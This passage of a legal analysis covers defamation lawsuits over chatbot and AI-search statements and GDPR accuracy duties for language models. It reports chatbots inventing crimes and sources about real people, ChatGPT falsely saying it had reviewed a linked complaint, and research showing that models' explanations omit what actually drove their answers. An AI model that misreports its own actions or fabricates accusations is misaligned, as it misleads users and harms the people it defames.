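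Adams decided only that a letter to a legal department might satisfy the rule from *Sullivan*, once the evidence shows who read the letters and what they did. Google also objected that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no rule that required him to do so at this stage. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

The posts on X were weaker support, since they concerned an older product and different statements. Adams still considered them because Google had combined Bard with Gemini. She also counted the invented sources as evidence of malice, noting that courts have treated fabrication that way. This comparison seems doubtful, because a reporter who invents a source knows that it is false, while a model can produce a fake one without any employee knowing.

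Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that Tennessee law does not presume damages. Adams found that Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury, even without proof of financial loss. Starbuck said he feared that someone would attack him or his family over the accusations, and that the assassination of the political commentator Charlie Kirk had made this fear worse. He also said that the police had arrested someone for threatening to kill him and that the FBI was investigating other threats. These allegations were enough under Tennessee law, and Google did not dispute damages under Delaware law, so the judge did not have to choose between the two.

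### What a chatbot's admissions are worth

Besides the figure of 2,843,917, Starbuck relied on an output that described Google's AI as having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but accepted it for the moment, because she could not rule out that the AI understood its own design. Nine months earlier, Volokh had written in *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) that such statements are not admissions by Google or evidence of the facts. He added that the company's knowledge matters, not the AI's.

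The way these systems work supports Volokh, especially on the number. A model normally has no record of who received which answers, either from its training or from the text it is given. To produce a correct count, Google would have had to search its logs for answers about Starbuck, separate the false ones from the true ones, remove duplicate users and give the model the result. A model can make up a seven-digit figure that looks like the result of such a search, just as it can make up a birthday.

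Chatbots have made false statements about their own actions. ChatGPT wrote that it had reviewed the complaint Riehl linked to, although it could not open the link. When GPT-4 withdrew the plagiarism claim, it wrote that it had done so "after further review", but nothing in Volokh's account suggests that it had consulted any source.

Research on models' reports about themselves is more mixed. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. But in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), models described themselves as inclined to take risks after Jan Betley and colleagues trained them to make risky economic choices, using examples that never described this behaviour. In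 *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic artificially activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time.

So Adams was right that a model's answers may contain some accurate information about the model. If Google had trained Gemini to disparage conservatives, Gemini's answers might describe that tendency. But Betley's team knew how they had trained their models and could compare the answers with those of models without that training. Starbuck has only an answer that Google attributes to manipulative questions. Even an accurate description of a tendency would not show why it was there. The bias could come from the training data without any executive wanting it, and a model has no access to a motive that nobody wrote down for it.

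A simple control would be to ask the same version of the AI the same questions about other people, including left-wing activists and people who do not exist. If it produced confessions of a plot against all of them, the confession about Starbuck would have no value as evidence. Confessions only about conservatives would justify a closer look at the model's training and instructions. Google's logs and internal messages would still be much better evidence than anything the chatbot writes about them. The outputs directly prove only what Google's AI wrote on a given day.

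### Later cases about notice

No appeal or further ruling in Starbuck's case had come to light by early December 2026, nor had any evidence from discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents. Other claimants are making similar arguments about notice.

One of them, Grybniak, is suing over outputs from Google and from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, he had settled a civil case with the US securities regulator without admitting wrongdoing, under provisions that do not require fraud. The AI products allegedly described the case as fraud and continued to do so after he informed both companies. An employee could check this claim by comparing the output with the settlement, which is about as easy as checking an invented quotation.

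James Keene's case against Google comes closest to the situation Volokh described. Keene, a former FBI operative whose story Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. In September 2026 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the case proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice, so the claim survived without the help of Delaware's lenient standard.

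Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error by its AI. If he can prove the apology, it would be far better evidence of Google's knowledge than a chatbot's confession, because it came from the company. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 alleges that an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first notice. Google should have been able to filter out that one claim.

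The amended complaint also covers newer descriptions of Keene as a "drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he also denies. A notice about a life sentence for murder does not obviously warn anyone about these descriptions, so Durkin may have to decide to what extent knowing about one false statement counts as knowing about later ones.

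## Proof of harm and how the cases have ended

A claimant who can prove that a company knew about a false statement still has to show that somebody else read it and, in most cases, that it caused harm. Both are hard to prove when the statement appeared in a chatbot's answer.

### Finding the readers

A newspaper prints an accusation in thousands of copies that anyone can look up. Adams, in her ruling on Robby Starbuck's case, cited *Fernandez v. RentGrow*, a 2024 federal appeals decision, for the rule that courts presume somebody read an article in a periodical with a circulation. A chatbot, by contrast, shows its answer to one person, who may close the window and forget it. Claimants often discover the problem by looking themselves up, which does not prove that anyone else saw the accusation.

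The claimant in *Fernandez* did not benefit from that presumption. A tenant-screening company had sent a landlord a report listing the claimant as a possible match for someone on a US sanctions list. The court held that he had not shown the kind of injury a federal lawsuit requires, because there was no evidence that anyone at the landlord's office had read that part of the report.

A developer's logs may record who asked about a claimant and what the model answered. But only the company can search them, and a court will usually order a search only after the case has survived a motion to dismiss. The model's wording also varies between users, so the claimant has to show that a particular person received one of the statements in the lawsuit. This is somewhat easier to prove for AI search summaries, because many people type similar searches and get similar text.

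Proving what readers did next can be even harder. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant, reads that she was convicted of arson, and rents the flat to somebody else. She will probably hear only that the flat is gone. *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), from the law firm Benesch, advises claimants to start collecting evidence early that people saw the statement, believed it and acted on it. Belief matters even in Delaware, where liability does not depend on it, because a reader who dismissed the accusation had no reason to treat the claimant differently.

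### When the law presumes harm

American common law has long presumed that certain accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime or was dishonest in their trade, cause harm. Lawyers call these statements defamatory per se, and a jury can award damages for them without evidence of a specific loss.

*Gertz v. Robert Welch*, the 1974 decision that made fault a requirement, also limited presumed damages. If a statement involves a matter of public concern, even a private claimant must prove actual malice to get them. A claimant who can prove only negligence must show actual injury, which can include humiliation and lost standing in the community as well as lost money.

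The limit does not apply to private matters. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency told five subscribers that a Vermont building firm was bankrupt, because one of its own teenage employees had confused the firm with one of the firm's former workers. The Supreme Court let an award of $350,000 stand without proof of actual malice, partly because the report went only to those five, who had agreed not to pass it on.

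A chatbot that confuses two builders and tells one customer that the wrong one is bankrupt has done something very similar. The small audience, which makes harm hard to prove, could therefore help a claimant get presumed damages. But in *Walters v. OpenAI*, according to *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025), Judge Cason treated the embezzlement story as a matter of public concern because it involved a publicly filed lawsuit, even though the real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. On that reasoning, an invented accusation becomes a matter of public concern whenever the model attaches it to a court case, which models often do. Quinn Emanuel expects most claimants to recover only for actual losses.

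English law also presumed damage from libel until the Defamation Act 2013 introduced a serious-harm test. In *Lachaux v. Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants must prove as a fact that the statement caused serious harm or was likely to, and that the seriousness of the words is not enough by itself. Judges may still infer harm from the meaning of the statement, how many people read it and who they were. Lachaux could rely on the circulation of national newspapers, but someone suing over a chatbot's answer may know of only one reader. That can be enough if the reader is an employer who withdrew a job offer, but probably not if it is a stranger who was curious about the name. A company has to show serious financial loss, so it needs evidence from its accounts or its customers.

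### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has better evidence of harm than any other known claimant. Founded in 2014, it grew into the state's largest solar contractor, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. On 2 September 2024, employees found that Google's AI Overview described the company as facing a lawsuit from Minnesota's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, although the attorney general had never sued it.

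Wolf River Electric's complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) quotes several versions of the claim that the attorney general had sued the company. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third listed Wolf River, which lends no money, among solar lenders accused of hiding fees, and mentioned court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. The attorney general had sued other solar businesses in both years, so the model seems to have added Wolf River to its descriptions of real cases.

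The first summary cited four web pages. Two of them, a press release from the attorney general and a local news story, listed the real defendants and never mentioned Wolf River Electric. PPC Land writes that none of the sources mentioned the company, but the company itself denies only that the other two, a Star Tribune article about hidden solar fees and an online review, reported a lawsuit against it. Google could therefore argue that genuine complaints drove some customers away.

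The customers' own explanations are the best answer to that argument. Wolf River Electric lists four losses from March 2025:

| Date | Project | Price | Reason the customer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Solar contract, cancelled | $39,680 | Lawsuits that appeared on Google |
| 4 March | Solar proposal, refused | $26,400 | Online research showing that the attorney general was suing |
| 5 March | Solar contract, cancelled | $150,000 | Google's claims about deceptive selling |
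| 11 March | A nonprofit's solar and lighting projects, cancelled | $174,044 | Several lawsuits involving the attorney general's office |

The customer with the $150,000 contract cancelled even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claims were false. A customer also sent a sales representative a screenshot of one of the summaries, which is direct evidence that someone had read it.

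The nonprofit's reason is weaker evidence, because Wolf River Electric does not allege that the nonprofit mentioned Google. The nonprofit might have heard the story elsewhere. On 27 February a Reddit user had written that the attorney general was suing Wolf River, and the company says that competitors repeated the claim to customers. American law generally holds the original publisher responsible when others repeat a statement, if the publisher could reasonably have foreseen the repetition. Google may therefore still be liable for these losses, but Wolf River would have to trace the story back to an AI Overview.

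Some of the damage went beyond lost sales. A person who had just interviewed for a job at Wolf River wrote on Reddit that the supposed lawsuit raised major red flags. Several summaries included advice to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River says several customers did, so the false claims may have caused the company some trouble with the authorities.

The four losses add up to about $390,000. Damages would normally cover lost profit, not the full price, since Wolf River no longer had to buy the 104 panels for the $150,000 system. But a letter the company served with its complaint put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of AI defamation disputes that cites the federal court's order. Quinn Emanuel gives the total claim as $110 million to $210 million.

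The listed losses equal less than 2% of the $24.7 million, and all of them happened in 2025. To prove the rest, Wolf River will have to estimate what it would have sold in 2024 without the summaries, perhaps by comparing its sales with those of similar installers. Google launched AI Overviews only in May 2024, and PPC Land reports that sales staff noticed the cancellations late that year. Google can also blame interest rates or competition for a fall in sales. A jury could easily believe the named customers and still reject most of the estimate.

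Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025 and served Google the next day. Google moved the case to federal court on 12 June. Defendants normally have 30 days to do this once they know that a case qualifies. On 9 January 2026, the federal court held that Google had acted too late and sent the case back to state court, without addressing whether the AI Overviews were defamatory. No later ruling on the merits had been found as of 15 November 2026.

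Google has said that mistakes can happen with any new technology and that it acted quickly to fix this one. But on 11 November 2025, eight months after the lawsuit began, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim that the attorney general was suing, according to PPC Land. This could matter for fault because Google had known about the falsehood since at least March.

### Why named customers help a private company

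Wolf River can ask customers to testify that they read the summary, believed it and took their business elsewhere. Only one person read the false story about Walters, and that reader checked it and rejected it. Walters himself testified that he had suffered no harm. Starbuck has not yet named the two people who he says approached him.

Wolf River has a good argument that it is a private figure and needs to prove only negligence, although Google can contest this. The contracts are especially important if the court follows Cason and treats a supposed lawsuit by the attorney general as a matter of public concern. Wolf River could not then get presumed damages by proving only negligence, but it could still recover the profit on each lost sale it can trace to Google.

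Public figures who prove actual malice may not need to show specific losses, such as lost contracts, because the Constitution then no longer prevents presumed damages. In practice this helps only a few of them, since proving actual malice usually requires internal messages showing what the defendant's employees knew. A company trying to prove lost business, by contrast, can start with its own order records. Public figures also tend to have critics already, which makes it harder to blame a cancelled invitation on one chatbot answer.

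Unlike a person, a company cannot suffer distress, so it may have little to recover if its customers stay, however serious the accusation was.

### Cases that ended without a ruling on the statement

Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator, sued Microsoft for $25 million in July 2023 after Bing merged his biography with that of a convicted terrorist. The merged text attributed to him an 18-year sentence for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. On 23 October 2024, the federal court in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury. A year later, Lambert found nothing in the court's records showing whether the arbitration had finished.

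Online services often include arbitration clauses in their terms of use. A person who has an account with the company whose AI gave a false answer about them may therefore lose the chance of a public trial, even if the answer went to someone else. The arbitrator's decision in Battle's case will not bind later courts.

Starbuck's first lawsuit ended faster. In April 2025 he sued Meta in Delaware because its AI had falsely described him as a participant in the Capitol riot and, he alleged, a Holocaust denier. He said he had notified Meta repeatedly. The parties settled that August without disclosing what, if anything, Meta paid, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias and hallucinations in its AI. The settlement left open whether Meta was at fault and how much his reputation had suffered. According to PPC Land, the media law scholar Nina Brown told reporters that she expects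 companies to settle cases where they are vulnerable. If she is right, the reported rulings will come disproportionately from weak claims like Walters's.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee got a response from Google without suing. On 30 October 2025, she wrote to its chief executive about Gemma, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, Gemma had answered that a state trooper had done so during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn wrote that there had been no such accusation or trooper, and that she had not run until 1998. The links Gemma supplied led to error pages or unrelated articles.

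Within days, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models. The company said Gemma was meant for developers and that people without technical expertise had been using it to ask factual questions. Developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, and copies people had already downloaded kept working. Blackburn did not have to show that any voter had read the answer to get this result. A private citizen who wrote the same letter would be unlikely to get a product withdrawn.

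Unlike most claimants, the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could identify a reader who believed the statement about him and acted on it. The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled his concert because Google's AI Overview called him a sex offender, and later apologised publicly. In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million. He alleged that the product was defectively designed and that the summary had also said he was convicted of sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm.

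Canadian common law presumes both falsity and damage once a claimant proves that the defendant published defamatory words about him. MacIsaac therefore seemed to have a strong position on harm, but he withdrew the lawsuit on 29 July 2026, before any court had ruled on his claims. Ridder reports that the notice gave no details and that neither side answered questions. He may have settled privately or decided that the case would cost too much.

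### Cases still open, and the absence of damages

James Keene, the former FBI operative suing Google in Illinois, has also tried to show that other people read the statements about him. His amended complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar AI Overviews. One Overview cited Wikipedia for the claim that he was serving a life sentence, but Keene says the article contained no such statement. When someone asked about his net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name belonged to a criminal, not a celebrity.

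Keene's figures are less careful. Bot Mutiny reports that the first page of his complaint asks for at least $2.5 million, while later pages ask for "$250.000.000", apparently $250 million. He also seeks compensation for specific financial losses but doesn't state an amount. He has named people who read the statements but hasn't yet said how much their actions cost him, whereas Wolf River can give the value of each cancelled contract.

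The Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning filed a lawsuit in Ireland against Microsoft and a news outlet over a published article. The outlet had used an AI chatbot to produce the article, which was about a broadcaster on trial for sexual misconduct and carried Fanning's photograph. Microsoft's news portal, MSN, then displayed it. The case resembles an ordinary libel claim because MSN showed the same page to many readers and Irish law does not require proof of a specific loss. Microsoft distributed the article, so a ruling against the company would not settle who is liable for a private answer from a chatbot. PPC Land's account, which runs to November 2025, mentions no outcome.

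In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024, mainly over copyright. It also complained that ChatGPT had attributed false material to it, including a made-up interview with a politician. The harm would be to ANI's reputation for accuracy, and it would be hard to measure unless subscribers left. OpenAI disputes the court's jurisdiction, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel described the case as pending in 2026. The firm also notes a January 2026 class action against xAI, in which a woman argues that sexualised images made by Grok defamed her because they looked like real photographs.

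As of early December 2026, no court is known to have awarded damages for a chatbot's statements. 報新聞 found no award in the five disputes it checked in mid-November, nor has any other case covered here led to one. The German claimants won orders to stop the statements, which require no proof of loss.

| Case | False statement | Forum | Stage reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | Embezzled from a gun-rights group | Georgia | Summary judgment, May 2025 | OpenAI won |
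| Battle v. Microsoft | Convicted of seditious conspiracy | Federal court, Maryland | Sent to arbitration, October 2024 | None public as of October 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Took part in the Capitol riot | Delaware | Settled, August 2025 | Advisory role; amount undisclosed |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault and other crimes | Delaware | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | Pending |
| Wolf River v. Google | Sued by the attorney general | Minnesota | Returned to state court, January 2026 | Pending |
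| Keene v. Google | Serving life for murder | Federal court, Illinois | Amended complaint, October 2026 | Pending |
| MacIsaac v. Google | Registered sex offender | Ontario | Withdrawn, July 2026 | No ruling |
| Fanning v. Microsoft | On trial for sexual misconduct | Ireland | Lawsuit filed | None reported as of November 2025 |
| ANI v. OpenAI | Invented interview attributed to ANI | Delhi | Jurisdiction disputed | Pending |
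| Two publishers v. Google | Linked to scams | Munich | Interim injunction, May 2026 | Order to stop; appeal planned |

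## What the duty of accuracy requires of a language model

Under the GDPR, a person can demand a correction even if nobody else has read the false statement. Suppose a pharmacist in Lyon asks a chatbot about herself and reads that a court convicted her of selling opioids illegally. There was no such trial, so she can demand a correction even though only she has seen the answer.

### From access to compensation

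She would probably start with Article 15, which entitles her to know whether the developer processes data about her and to receive a copy. The developer must also tell her who has received the data and whatever it knows about where the data came from. It normally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. She doesn't have to give a reason. The EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings on EU law bind national courts, held in *FT v DW* (2023) that a patient could demand his dental records even if he wanted them to sue the dentist.

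The reply could also help her if the developer can't name any source for the conviction, since that comes close to admitting that the model invented it. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the Court held that people can normally insist on the names of those who received their data, not just categories such as "advertisers". If chatbot users count as recipients, an access request might identify the people who read the false statement, whom defamation claimants find hard to trace. Developers would object that users have a right to privacy too, and no court seems to have decided the point.

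Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify data that are inaccurate in view of the purposes for which they process them. Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, explains that a controller must do this on its own initiative. A developer whose tests show that its model invents convictions therefore can't wait for an affected person to complain, as it could if it became liable only after being notified.

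If she does write, Article 16 gives her the right to have inaccurate data about her rectified "without undue delay". She has to show that the data are personal, concern her and are wrong, but not that anyone read them, that they harmed her or that they resulted from carelessness. This suits a rule meant to prevent harm, because a correction made only after an employer had read about the conviction would be too late. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, has the same wording.

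Article 16 also covers incomplete data. If prosecutors had investigated the pharmacist and then dropped the case, a chatbot's answer that mentioned only the investigation would be accurate, but she could ask for it to include that the case was dropped.

Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person who disputes the accuracy of her data demand that the developer stop using it while checking her objection. Article 19 requires the developer to tell recipients about a correction unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If users count as recipients, the developer might have to write to everyone who had read the false statement about her. That would be hard for a newspaper, but a chatbot company often has both the conversation and the user's e-mail address.

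Article 17 lets people have their personal data erased on certain grounds, for example when the controller no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. It makes exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Erasure suits an invented conviction better than a wrong date of birth, because the conviction has no correct version. According to Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, European regulators noted in 2024 that OpenAI steered people from rectification to erasure when ChatGPT's complexity made a correction unfeasible. Erasure may not suit a pharmacist who wants customers to find her through the chatbot.

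Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies with these principles. Walters lost his defamation case partly because he had no expert to say what a careful developer would have done. Under the GDPR, a regulator can ask the developer to produce its error tests and explain how it handles corrections.

Compensation under Article 82 is harder to get than a correction. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that compensation requires damage as well as an infringement, although the damage can be distress and doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year it held that the controller is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault. The pharmacist could claim only for her own distress, since nobody else saw the answer. She might not receive any money, because the Court ruled in 2024, in a case brought by a Latvian journalist, that an apology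 can be sufficient compensation if it fully makes up for the damage.

Regulators can impose much larger sums, fining a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's accuracy principle. They can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, but the duty to correct inaccurate data applies regardless of fault.

None of this would help a company like Wolf River Electric, because Article 1 limits the regulation's protection to natural persons. A statement about a business can still be personal data if it reveals something about an identifiable individual. For example, a false report that a one-woman pharmacy committed fraud is also a statement about its owner.

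### Whether the model itself contains personal data

The developer may tell the pharmacist that it has no record of a conviction to correct. Unlike a database with a row for each person, a language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to her in particular. European regulators have disagreed about whether those numbers can be personal data.

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that the numbers stored in a language model are not personal data. Before training, software splits all text into fragments called tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts the model's numbers to reflect which tokens tend to follow which others. After "Mü", the token "ller" may be more likely than "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort. In the commissioner's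 view, this is a fact about language, not about anyone called Mia Müller. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but those point to a particular device or car, and through it to a person.

The commissioner also considers attacks in which researchers got models to reproduce personal details from their training data. When deciding whether a person is identifiable, EU law counts only means that are lawful and don't require disproportionate effort. The commissioner doubts that these attacks qualify, because they take expertise and money, and because the attacker needs the training data to tell a memorised detail from an invented one.

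In one of the paper's examples, which closely resembles the pharmacist's case, a person types their name into an organisation's chatbot and it returns false information about them. The commissioner concludes that this person has rights of access, rectification and possibly erasure over the chatbot's input and output, but not over the model. In a footnote, the commissioner adds that the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model either.

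Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish regulator, concludes that a model trained on personal data does not always fall outside the definition of personal data, and that regulators must decide case by case. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance both of extracting personal data about the people in its training data and of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, even by accident.

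The Board adds that a model can never be anonymous if its developer designed it to use personal data from its training to answer questions about specific people. OpenAI has scored its models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The company would therefore find it hard to maintain that such answers are an accident, even though developers would say that a general chatbot is designed to answer all sorts of questions.

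The Board has the better argument about well-known facts. Anyone can ask a chatbot where a famous politician was born and get the right answer without attacking the model. The Hamburg commissioner points out that an output may match the training data by coincidence, but coincidence can't explain thousands of correct birthplaces. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), also acknowledges that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. The Hamburg paper stresses that no key can restore the whole training set from the model, but a claimant needs only one fact about herself.

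The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* takes a middle position, arguing that a model contains only the small amount of personal data it memorised because the data occurred often in training. On this view, a model might contain personal data about a president but none about a pharmacist. Extracting the data requires a suitable prompt, and whether anybody is reasonably likely to use one depends on the application.

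An invented conviction fits poorly into all of these theories. No document in the training data mentioned it, so it cannot be extracted in the usual sense. The Board writes that people may be able to obtain inaccurate data from a model, "because statistically inferred". But DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it seems odd to say that the model contains all three as data. That description would be much more natural if the model had given the same wrong date every time. A regulator could test for consistency by repeating the question a few hundred times, although the Board does not say how often the same answer would have to appear.

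When the developer runs the chatbot itself, the dispute affects the remedy more than the duty. Both regulators would treat the sentence about the conviction as personal data once the chatbot has written it. On the Hamburg commissioner's view, a filter that keeps the sentence from users should be enough. If the model itself contains the false claim of a conviction, a filter leaves inaccurate data in place, and the pharmacist could argue that the developer must change the model. The developer could answer that a filter is the only reasonable step.

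The dispute matters more for models that anyone can download. Under the Hamburg approach, a developer that only publishes such a model has nothing to correct, and each business that builds a chatbot with it is responsible for what the chatbot writes. Under the Board's approach, the developer may have distributed personal data along with the model. Its duty to correct that data might then extend to copies it can't reach, such as those of Gemma that kept working after Google withdrew the model from its website.

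The Hamburg approach has its own problem, because an output doesn't exist until someone asks for it. By the time the pharmacist complains, the false answer remains only in her chat history and perhaps in a log, and correcting the log would not help her. A right to rectify outputs is useful only if it covers future answers, and those depend on the model. So even a regulator who accepts that models contain no personal data has to consider what a model is likely to generate next.

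The Board's Opinion guides national regulators but doesn't bind courts, and the Irish questions concerned whether developers process data lawfully, not whether the data are accurate. The Court of Justice could settle the matter, but the Hamburg paper noted in 2024 that the Court had not ruled on whether language models store personal data, and no such ruling was known as of early December 2026.

### What "accurate" means for a system that predicts text

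A developer could also argue that the output was accurate because it correctly reflected which words the model had assigned a high probability. The Court of Justice has accepted a similar argument about exams. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted access to his answer script. The Court held that the script was his personal data, but that he could not use the right to rectification to correct his wrong answers. The script was kept to record what he knew that day, and the wrong answers recorded this accurately. It would have been inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed it up with another candidate's script.

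*Nowak* protects a developer that stores the false conviction in a file of known errors to test its next model. That protection doesn't extend to the chatbot's answer, because a user who asks about the pharmacist wants to learn about that person rather than about the model.

The Court applied the same reasoning in *Deldits* (2025). Hungary had granted refugee status to an Iranian transgender man but listed him as female in its asylum register, although he had submitted medical certificates of his male gender identity. The authority refused to change the entry because he had not proved he had undergone surgery. The Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose for which the authority collected the data. If the purpose was to identify him, the entry had to show the gender he lived in, not the one recorded at birth. Hungary could require relevant and sufficient evidence, but not proof of surgery,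 and it could not refuse the correction because its law had no procedure for recognising a change of gender.

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in a 2024 consultation that how accurate a generative AI model's output must be depends on the model's purpose. A model that helps game designers invent plots doesn't need to produce accurate statements about people, but one that summarises customers' complaints does. The regulator also distinguishes the accuracy of personal data from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system is right, and doesn't expect any system to be right every time. But it says that a developer whose model is too unreliable for factual use should take measures to stop people from using it that way.

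This approach gives developers some latitude because they choose the purpose. OpenAI could describe ChatGPT as a writing assistant and say that nobody should look people up with it, but people do, and ChatGPT answers them. As with disclaimers, a purpose that appears only in the terms of use shouldn't count for much if the company's advertising contradicts it.

In May 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published a report by its ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but observed that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers as accurate, including answers about people. It therefore said developers should warn users that the text may be "biased or made up". Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) reported that the taskforce considered such measures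 helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". The taskforce didn't specify what would be sufficient, or what error rate it would tolerate.

The taskforce also wrote that developers can't use technical impossibility as an excuse, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. This conflicts less than it seems to with the words "every reasonable step". No company can reasonably do the impossible, but a developer that can't remove false information from a model may still be able to block the answer, make the chatbot check a source first, or have it decline to answer.

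The strictest view, which noyb takes in its complaints, is that a biography offered as an answer must be true. Developers object that this would amount to a ban, because no language model could meet the standard. But it would be a ban only if a chatbot had to answer every question about every person. A model that abstained whenever it had no reliable source on the pharmacist would state nothing false about her. The main drawback of the strict view is that models would also withhold correct answers, and the tests of abstention suggest that they could withhold many.

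For a plain biography, the strict view and the purpose-based view lead to the same result, because its purpose is to tell the reader about someone's life. They differ over fiction and openly uncertain answers. If a user asks for a short story about a pharmacist who sells opioids and the model happens to use a real person's name, the story would probably not be inaccurate under the purpose-based view, though that person might still have a defamation claim. If the model writes that it is unsure but thinks someone was born in 1971, the British regulator's guidance on inferences helps the developer, because the regulator asks organisations to mark statistical guesses as guesses so that nobody takes them for facts. An invented conviction presented as fact would be inaccurate on either view.

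High average accuracy doesn't resolve an individual's request for correction. A model that gets 99% of its biographies right may satisfy a regulator that the developer has taken reasonable steps under Article 5. But the pharmacist's biography is in the other 1%, and Article 16 entitles her to have the data about her corrected.

### Who has to prove the error

Article 5(2) puts the burden of showing compliance on the developer, but the developer doesn't have to accept every complaint. The leading case is *TU and RE v Google* (2022). A manager of several investment companies and his former partner asked Google to stop linking to articles that criticised the companies' investment model. Other publications had accused the operator of the website that published the articles of running negative reports about companies and then offering to delete them for money. Google refused the request, saying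 it didn't know whether the articles were accurate.

The Court required the person requesting removal of a link to show that the information, or at least a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. That person only has to provide evidence they could reasonably be expected to find, and does not need to win a court judgment against the website first. If the evidence is sufficient, the search engine must remove the link. It does not have to investigate or ask the website to respond. If the inaccuracy is not obvious from the evidence, the search engine may wait for a court to decide.

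The pharmacist could meet this standard with an extract from her criminal record. Turley was also well placed to meet it, since anyone could confirm that The Washington Post had never published the article ChatGPT quoted. Someone whom a chatbot accuses of an affair or of cruelty to colleagues would find it harder, because no official record would show that these things had not happened.

It isn't clear that a chatbot's developer should benefit from the requirement that an inaccuracy be manifest. The Court set that demanding standard because removing a link affects a publisher's freedom of expression and the public's access to an article, and because a search engine did not write the article. If a model made up the conviction, there is no publisher to protect. In *Deldits*, which concerned ordinary rectification, the Court asked for relevant and sufficient evidence but did not require the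 error to be manifest. That seems the better model for invented claims. The stricter test fits AI search summaries that accurately report what a web page claims. The Munich court made a similar distinction when it refused to treat Google's own sentences like links.

A third ruling suggests that some controllers must act before anybody complains. In *Russmedia* (2025), an unknown person had posted an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds website that used a woman's photographs and telephone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The website removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the website's operator was itself a controller. The operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's consent. It could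 not rely on the EU's liability exemption for hosting companies to avoid these duties.

The data about the woman were false, but the rules on sensitive data still applied to them. By analogy, a developer whose chatbot invents details of someone's sex life or health might have to screen for such statements in advance, instead of waiting for a notice. The analogy is limited because a classifieds website can ask an advertiser for proof of identity before it publishes, whereas a chatbot has no advertiser to ask and composes its answer in seconds. The case also did not concern criminal convictions, which come under a separate provision, Article 10.

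These rulings largely settle how to judge accuracy and how much evidence a person must bring, but they give much less guidance on how to correct an error. Google could eliminate the error by removing a link, and Hungary could do so by changing one entry in a register. None of the controllers had a system that might repeat the same falsehood in different words, so the Court has not had to decide how many repetitions a controller may allow before it has failed to rectify the error.

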